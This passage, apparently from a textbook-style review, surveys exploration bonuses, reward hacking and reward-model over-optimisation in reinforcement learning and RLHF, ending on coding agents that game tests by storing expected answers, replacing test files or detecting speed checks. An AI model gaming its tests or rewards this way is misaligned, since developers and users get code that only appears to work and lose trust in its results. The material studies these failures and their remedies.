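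The bonus gives the model something to learn even from questions it always gets right. On six mathematics benchmarks, it raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B from 47.1% with GRPO to 51.1%, and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. But it can't help with questions the model never solves. For those, Hu and colleagues restart the model from a promising point in a failed attempt. Without the bonus, restarting raised pass@1 by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.2. Using both methods brought pass@1 to 52.0% and pass@16 to 73.2%.

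The combined method gained less on Nemotron-1.5B, which started with higher scores. It raised pass@1 from 57.9% to 58.9% and pass@16 from 77.2% to 79.8%. This is consistent with the bonus helping stronger models less, although Cui and colleagues obtained larger gains on their larger model.

Designers can also drop the bonus and train for pass@k directly, much as RePPO does in Craftax. If p is the chance of a correct answer, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises it by

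k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

times as much. With k at 10, this factor is 3.9 for a question with a 10% success rate and 0.02 for one with 50%. Training therefore concentrates on hard questions and nearly stops pushing once a question is fairly easy. A correct answer earns credit only to the extent that the other answers might all have been wrong.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, developed a less noisy way to train for this objective. Across five mathematics benchmarks, its average pass@256 was higher than that of an earlier pass@k method, by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They report that it also beat GRPO. The method doesn't require choosing a bonus weight, but researchers must still choose k, and the model still learns nothing from a question if none of its sampled answers are correct.

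### A novelty bonus for a search agent

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a bonus on a model with a search tool. They introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can search up to T times. Varying k and T separately distinguishes the benefit of repeated attempts from the benefit of more searching. Some questions need at least two searches in sequence. For example, the agent must find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality.

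They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions of this two-step kind. Each question came with ten paragraphs to search, two of them relevant. The plain reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The bonus version added 0.1 if no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. In the table, a question counts as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was correct. Each attempt could use up to five searches.

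| Training | Solved | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | | |
| Imitating expert searches | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| Plain reward | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain reward and novelty bonus | 78 | 4 | 3 |

The plain reward thus increased the number of questions the agent could solve by four, and the reward with the bonus increased it by one. However, a memory conflict stopped the bonus run in epoch 8 of 10, after 700 of 1,000 steps. The agent with the plain reward was also at 78 after 850 steps, so the difference may come entirely from the length of training. Zhai and colleagues call the result indicative and plan to repeat the experiment.

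They argue that the bonus didn't help because the agent's searches were already varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the untrained model used an average of 40 different sequences of searches, and plain reinforcement learning raised this to 46. The bonus may also have rewarded variety in the wrong place. In all five questions that the plain reward made solvable, the untrained model had found the right first paragraph but failed to use it properly. The improvement came from better reasoning between searches, which the bonus didn't reward. A bonus might have helped more after imitation, which cut the number of search sequences to 15.

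### New abilities or sharper old ones

How much an exploration bonus could help depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a model. Yue and others argued in 2025 that, on mathematics, it makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Zhai and colleagues summarise evidence that trained models solve more problems when allowed few attempts at each, but the base model, which has not had reinforcement learning, catches up as the number of attempts grows. Song and colleagues add that the base model is often ahead at 512 attempts.

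At very large values of k, lucky guesses can also raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 512 blind guesses would have a 40% chance of including the right one. An untrained model that scatters its answers widely could therefore look more able than it is.

Cui and colleagues accept that performance reaches a ceiling if entropy runs out, but they attribute this to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. If they are right, better control of entropy should raise the ceiling. Zhai and colleagues disagree with the sceptics in the case of agents. On the two-step questions, their trained agent was slightly behind the untrained model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and ahead with 64 attempts (81% against 77%), the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

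This is weak evidence of new abilities. Only six questions were solved by one model and not the other, and if each were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also does not show that a model cannot solve a question, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt fails all 64 about half the time. The evidence for a difference from imitation is stronger, since nine questions were solved only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation.

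Exploration bonuses have a similar role on either view. Even Zhai and colleagues think training mostly shifts probability among strategies the untrained model already uses. A bonus can preserve a rare strategy long enough for the task reward to reinforce it, but it can't reward an attempt the model never makes. Its benefit should therefore be easier to see in pass@k than in single-answer accuracy, and a test that reports only single-answer accuracy may miss it.

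### Paying for a useful habit

Some of the clearest gains come from bonuses for a particular behaviour. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a 35-billion-parameter model proves exercises from mathematics textbooks and may consult the book as it works. The bonus goes to correct proofs in which the model successfully opened or searched the book at least once. It starts as large as the reward for a correct proof and shrinks to a quarter of that. Tool credit, another addition, reduces the credit for steps in which the model used the book in a clearly unhelpful way. All other training settings were identical.

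| Reward | Correct proofs | Attempts that used the book |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.5% | 36.9% |
| Correct proof only | 74.9% | 6.7% |
| With tool credit | 76.2% | 7.0% |
| With the bonus | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| With both | 79.5% | 58.4% |

The plain reward added 23.4 points, and the bonus added another 2.1. The model trained on the plain reward had almost stopped opening the book, presumably because it could solve more exercises without help. The bonus reversed this, and it helped more on subjects absent from training (2.9 points) than on new exercises from familiar books (1.1 points). The bonus and tool credit together added 4.6 points, more than the sum of their separate gains, whereas the gains from the two improvements to the robot arm in *AtomicRL* overlapped. Tool credit probably had little effect without the bonus because the model rarely used the book. This bonus resembles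 a shaping reward, because its designers knew in advance which behaviour would help.

A penalty can serve the same purpose as a bonus. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to do household tasks in a text game, such as cleaning a knife and putting it away. Small agents often get stuck repeating a failed action. Whenever the game repeated a message from earlier in the episode, the agent lost 1/40 of the reward for success. In an episode of fixed length, this is equivalent to a bonus for new messages. When episodes can end early, however, a bonus would reward the agent for continuing to wander, whereas a penalty does not.

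Dupty and colleagues trained two agents with identical settings apart from the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalty had cut repeated observations in unfamiliar homes from 62% to 37% and raised the share of episodes in which the agent found the object it needed from 65% to 86%. The agent trained with the penalty also completed its tasks considerably more often. This is good evidence that discouraging repetition helps a small model. Dupty and colleagues expect larger models to get stuck less often, which would leave less repetition for the penalty to correct.

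### How strong was the plain baseline?

Using identical settings with and without a bonus isolates the bonus's effect, but the plain baseline may perform better with different settings. Some of plain GRPO's settings also affect exploration, including the clipping limits that Park and colleagues studied, and these would need as much tuning as the bonus weight for a fair comparison.

The 2026 comparisons here don't establish whether the gains would survive that. Most bonuses in mathematics add between 1 and 5 points, less than the 9 points that Khatri and colleagues gained by changing numerical precision alone, so correcting an overlooked setting in the baseline could raise scores more than the bonus does.

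## The boat race: a hand-written score pursued at the expense of the task

An exploration bonus can draw an agent away from its task, and so can a score that seems to measure the task. In the video game CoastRunners, boats race around a course. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play for this score by circling in an isolated lagoon. It kept knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

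The targets work like a shaping reward, since they lead the player along the route. But they also reward circling, as the reward for the simulated bicycle did. Suppose a boat hits 50 targets on its way to the finish. It could instead hit 60 in twenty laps of the lagoon, and keep circling for as long as the game lasts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a formal example of the same problem. If the proxy even slightly rewards a state on the way to the goal, an agent that maximises its average reward may stay in that state for good, because moving on to the goal means a long wait before it can get any more reward.

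### Why the score looked reasonable

OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. This assumption is sensible for human players, because nearly all of them try to finish, and the further they get, the more targets they pass.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers usually choose a reward this way, by imagining normal behaviour and picking something that tracks their goal under it. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation may not hold in situations that the base policy never reaches, and training can lead the agent to them.

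This is a case of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the effect in 30,400 experiments on small artificial environments. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy reward harder. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure doesn't show how often a designer's reward would fail.

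Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is represented by a point recording how often it takes each action in each state, and these points fill a solid with flat faces. At first, optimisation can move directly towards higher proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the two are reasonably similar. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy reward may lower the true reward.

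### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a stricter definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

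Suppose the true objective in the boat race is the average share of the course completed, and the lagoon is halfway round. The table uses invented scores to compare three policies under two proxies.

| Policy | Share completed | Game score | Point for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 0.5 | 120 | 0 |
| Finish the race | 1 | 100 | 1 |

The game score is hackable, because switching from finishing to circling raises it by 20 and halves the share completed. The point for finishing is not hackable among these three policies, but it becomes hackable if we add a fourth that finishes one race in ten and otherwise stays at the start. Switching from circling in the lagoon to this fourth policy raises the average point for finishing from 0 to 0.1 but lowers the average share completed from 0.5 to 0.1.

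Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This still holds when only near-optimal policies are considered. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition in tasks without endings. Other unhackable proxies exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies.

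The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that training will go wrong. An agent trained on the point for finishing has no reason to settle on the fourth policy, since finishing every race earns ten times as much. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy may never be hacked.

### Bigger networks and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how agents trained on flawed rewards behave as they become more capable. They wrote nine such rewards for the Atari game Riverraid and for simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood glucose. Some rewards gave the wrong weight to part of the goal, such as avoiding lane changes. Others measured something related to the goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measured the right thing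 over too small an area.

In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain size while the proxy reward rose. They also tried longer training, finer control over a car's acceleration and more infection tests in the epidemic. Each change lowered the true reward in the environment where they tried it, though the proxy reward stayed about the same with finer control or more tests.

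In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, and a designer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of this. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If the car on the ramp stops and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.6, even though the stopped car never gets onto the highway.

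The correlation between the proxy and the true reward was little use as a warning either, because in most of the environments the two were still strongly positively correlated across runs of the trained agents.

Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards to be flawed, so five failures out of nine doesn't estimate how often rewards fail in practice. The count also depends on how they made the agents stronger. With a Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. In the glucose simulation, the "true" objective was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient and the proxy was the risk to the patient's health, but later researchers swapped the two.

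Laidlaw and colleagues repeated three of the tests with a remedy. They subtracted a penalty from the proxy reward when the agent's mix of situations and actions differed from the base policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 |
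| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 |
| Proxy with penalty | −1,150 | −11.2 | −47,600 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 |

Training on the proxy alone was far worse than not training at all. With the penalty, the agents achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the epidemic. These results use the best of several penalty weights, which a designer could identify only by measuring the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in today's large models, where the proxy and the true reward agree at first but later diverge.

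### Repair by trial and error

The usual response to a bad reward is to watch what the agent does, edit the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

They then studied the practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

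Thirty participants, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. The plain task reward would have worked with every algorithm on offer, but 97% shaped it anyway. In 53% of cases, the final reward made the wrong behaviour optimal for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from worst to best and gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever, much as the boat stayed in its lagoon. Most participants judged how good each situation was on its own, overlooking how rewards add up over time.

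Many also tuned their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because "clearly better" meant an average of four more steps without hunger per episode, and any earlier reward could meet it with any of the three algorithms.

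In a larger and more convincing computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms with each of 107 rewards that participants had written, and ranked the rewards by the true objective. The rank correlation between pairs of algorithms, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, DDQN (a variant of DQN) spent a total of 232,055 steps without hunger during training, while A2C (which learns from fresh experience, as PPO does) spent 107 steps. The researchers had picked this example for its large gap, and in 30 new runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large difference. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task reward.

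These results come from one small task, and with only ten runs per reward, chance must account for some of the disagreement between rankings. They are still good evidence that a reward tuned on one algorithm may not suit another. They also complicate comparisons between algorithms, since a new method can look better simply because its inventors tuned the reward for it.

### Why repairs can bring less and less

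Designers tend to fix the most damaging fault first, because it is the easiest to see. Suppose that three faults lower the true objective by 30, 10 and 2 points. Fixing the last one gains only 2 points, which may be less than the difference between two random seeds. When gains are that small, the designer is partly choosing edits that happened to get good seeds, and an edit that seems to help may only suit the current algorithm. Each term added to the reward can also introduce a new fault.

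However, the gains don't have to shrink steadily. If the course had three loops that each earned more points than finishing, removing the targets from the first two would leave the boat circling in the third, and only the last repair would get it to finish. So a few failed repairs are weak evidence that the next one will fail.

Repairs to a reward are much more likely to work if the designer measures the true objective separately. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and another to help the algorithm learn. *Eureka* chose its rewards using a separate task score, and they kept improving over several rounds.

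Where no such score exists, an expert's preferences can be used instead. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference in each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert. Without ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so 12 agreements out of 15 give 0.6. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward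 Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), found that the same score helped people choose between ready-made rewards in the food-and-water world.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated the repairs. Their program trains an agent on the flawed reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that had been scored too highly. In the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations and a small grid world, two rounds of repair were enough to match or beat every rival method. The preferences came from a simulated judge that used the true reward, which favoured the method. The repaired reward was still a proxy, and in the glucose simulation, training on it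 for longer eventually made the patient's results worse.

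## Learned reward models and the curve of over-optimisation

A racing game has a built-in score, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers of language models often learn the reward from human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the score it gives an answer becomes the reward. That score is also a proxy, and a language model can learn to raise it without giving better answers.

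### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number R for each answer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the standard way to train one. A language model that has learned to imitate good answers writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The method assumes that the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

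1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Under this rule, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers A 73% of the time if A leads by 1 point and 95% of the time if it leads by 3.

Developers then optimise the score in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score, with no further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Either way, the answers drift away from the kind the reward model learned from, and its scores become less reliable.

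The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model and π(y) is its probability after optimisation. If the original model chooses evenly between two answers and the optimised model picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or 0.37. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so researchers often use its square root, d, which is 1.2 for 10 answers and 2.4 for 1,000.

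### A large model in place of the judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true objective changes as d grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated this "gold" model's score as the true objective and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers.

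One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, but averaged over many prompts the gold score rose smoothly and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R, set to zero at the start, with these curves:

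- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

They chose the formulas for their fit to the data and did not derive them from theory. However, the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using samples of up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

The table gives example values for both curves. α is 1 in each, and β is 0.1 for best-of-n sampling and 0.5 for reinforcement learning. These parameters are invented, so the table doesn't show which method is better.

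| d | Best-of-n score | Change | Reinforcement learning score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | +0.90 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | +0.70 | 1.31 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 2.10 | +0.50 | 1.35 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 2.40 | +0.30 | 1.23 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 2.50 | +0.10 | 0.98 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 2.40 | −0.10 | 0.62 | −0.35 |

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd. It peaks at d = 5 with a score of 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 with a score of about 1.36. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, where Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails. On both curves the marginal gain shrinks from the first step and turns negative after the peak. Shrinking gains can also end in a harmless plateau, as on the curve by Khatri and colleagues, so a designer can't use them to predict whether harm will follow.

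Returns diminish even faster when measured by the number of answers sampled. On the same best-of-n curve, going from 10 answers to 100 adds 0.50, going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.30, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 0.20. Reaching the peak would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With real proxies the score can start to fall much sooner, since even 60,000 answers correspond to a d of only 3.2.

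Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so values of d are not directly comparable between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Moving the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all proxy sizes, and β fell as the proxy grew. In the worked example, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

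More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training on four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger networks often exploited a flawed reward more. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

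Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score then keeps rising, on average, at half the proxy's rate. For it to fall, the errors must get worse as the answers change. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

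### What the KL penalty changes

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward during training:

R(y) − λ · log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The logarithm averaged over the model's answers is the KL divergence, so a larger weight λ keeps the model closer to where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. It only made the model stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

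Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether such a penalty can guarantee good results. They write the proxy reward as the true quality of a response plus an error, and show that the guarantee depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If instead one in 100,000 of its answers has an error above a million, it still gains at least 10 points, but the divergence is about 0.0003. The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the divergence approaches zero and the typical answer is no better than before. If the errors were normally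 distributed with standard deviation 1, giving answers with errors above 1,000 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000.

The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true quality without bound.

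Tests of two open reward models found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. The tests also included a search for text with unusually high scores. Using the best text from this search 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for over-optimisation in these models, though a stronger search might find worse errors.

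Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on an answer's quality. In one of their examples, a proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on average ones. The errors are light-tailed and have a mean of zero at every level of quality. But the very highest scores go almost entirely to average answers with large positive errors, so extreme optimisation produces answers of average quality.

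### Several judges instead of one

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. As the reward, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four proxies score an answer at 3 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 8, the average rises to 4 but the lowest score stays at 3, so under the lowest-score rule the model gains nothing from the fifth proxy's error.

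With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy. The gain was about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Simply averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation with the noisy labels. These gains compare scores at the end of optimisation, when the gold score for a single proxy has often fallen from its peak, so stopping early would have captured part of them.

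In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles needed a KL penalty weight of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensembles still helped when the proxies were almost as large as the language model. But they can't correct an error that all five proxies share, and training on the same data makes shared errors likely.

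### Rewards that flatten out

Designers can also build diminishing returns into the reward on purpose. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01, so the model has little reason to chase extreme scores. (This isn't potential-based shaping and can change which policy is best.)

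Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO for one pass through the data, and another model then compared its answers with those of the starting model. The table shows how often this judge preferred the trained model, after a correction for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
| Five reward models merged into one | 60.7% |
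| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits move. As the average score rises during training, so does the highest reward available.

The sigmoid helps a developer who watches training closely much less than the contrast between 0.1% and 70.8% suggests. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it did little to improve the best checkpoint, the saved version with the highest win rate. Its main benefit is keeping the win rate high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The training reward also levels off during that period, so developers can tell when to stop without repeated outside tests.

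### Fresh comparisons

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimised model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score. In the worked example at d = 2.7, the second round adds 0.94, the third 0.55 and the fourth 0.39.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds on a small language model, again scoring its outputs with a gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of that benefit came from having more data, but training on only the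 latest comparisons also gave a large improvement over the first round, so using recent comparisons helped too.

Restarting from the original language model in each round was also important. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

A remedy for over-optimisation may help less when the reward model is already good. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a penalty on the size of the training gradient. This penalty clearly beat a KL penalty when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, where there was less reward hacking to prevent, periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model worked slightly better than the gradient penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the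 Tail*, find that over-optimisation arises because reward models can't tell excellent answers from merely great ones. They substantially reduced it by scoring answers against written criteria designed to make that distinction.

### Tests on newer models

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve, so the data support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this particular formula.

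In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe with a simple formula. Their theory treats the quality of each answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. On average, the best of N draws is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. The peak should therefore grow only with √(log M).

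The experiment used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak for the smallest proxy. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. Growth with log M explained 99.0%, but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The theory also gives a rule for when to stop optimising. The useful KL divergence grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

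The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit of more comparisons may come partly from more varied prompts. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a model by reinforcement learning.

Some imperfect proxies can be optimised without performance eventually falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and others that identifies four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Results on current models are also mixed. In experiments by Fu and colleagues using the raw score, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed, while Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving gradually. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found reward hacking on some sets of problems and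 not on others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n sampling but kept rising with a more pessimistic way of choosing answers.

Experiments with a gold model also miss one source of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues point out that human judges sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A proxy that predicted those choices perfectly would still reward answers for looking good, and a gold model trained on the same kind of choices can't reveal the problem.

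## Coding agents that game their tests, and penalties meant to stop them

Developers who train a model to write code usually don't need a learned reward model, because they can run the code and reward the model if the code passes a set of tests. A persuasive explanation can't change the test results. This reward is verifiable, but it's still a proxy, because the tests check only part of what the developers want.

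### How to pass without doing the task

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and the tests try it on three lists. The model can write a real sorting function, write one that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers, or, if it can edit the test file, replace the tests with ones that always pass. All three earn the full reward, but only the first is useful. Adding more tests makes it harder for the model to store the answers but doesn't stop it from replacing the tests.

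The same problem arises when the check measures speed. In one task from *why do models task game*, a model has to make a dashboard's chart engine draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds. It could write faster code, or code that draws less of the chart whenever it detects the speed test.

Cheating can spread quickly in training because the same trick often works on every problem, while honest solutions differ from problem to problem. If a model solves 20% of the problems honestly and a trick passes the tests every time, the trick earns five times as much reward. Similarly, the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners could either finish the race or circle for points.

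### Partial credit for each test

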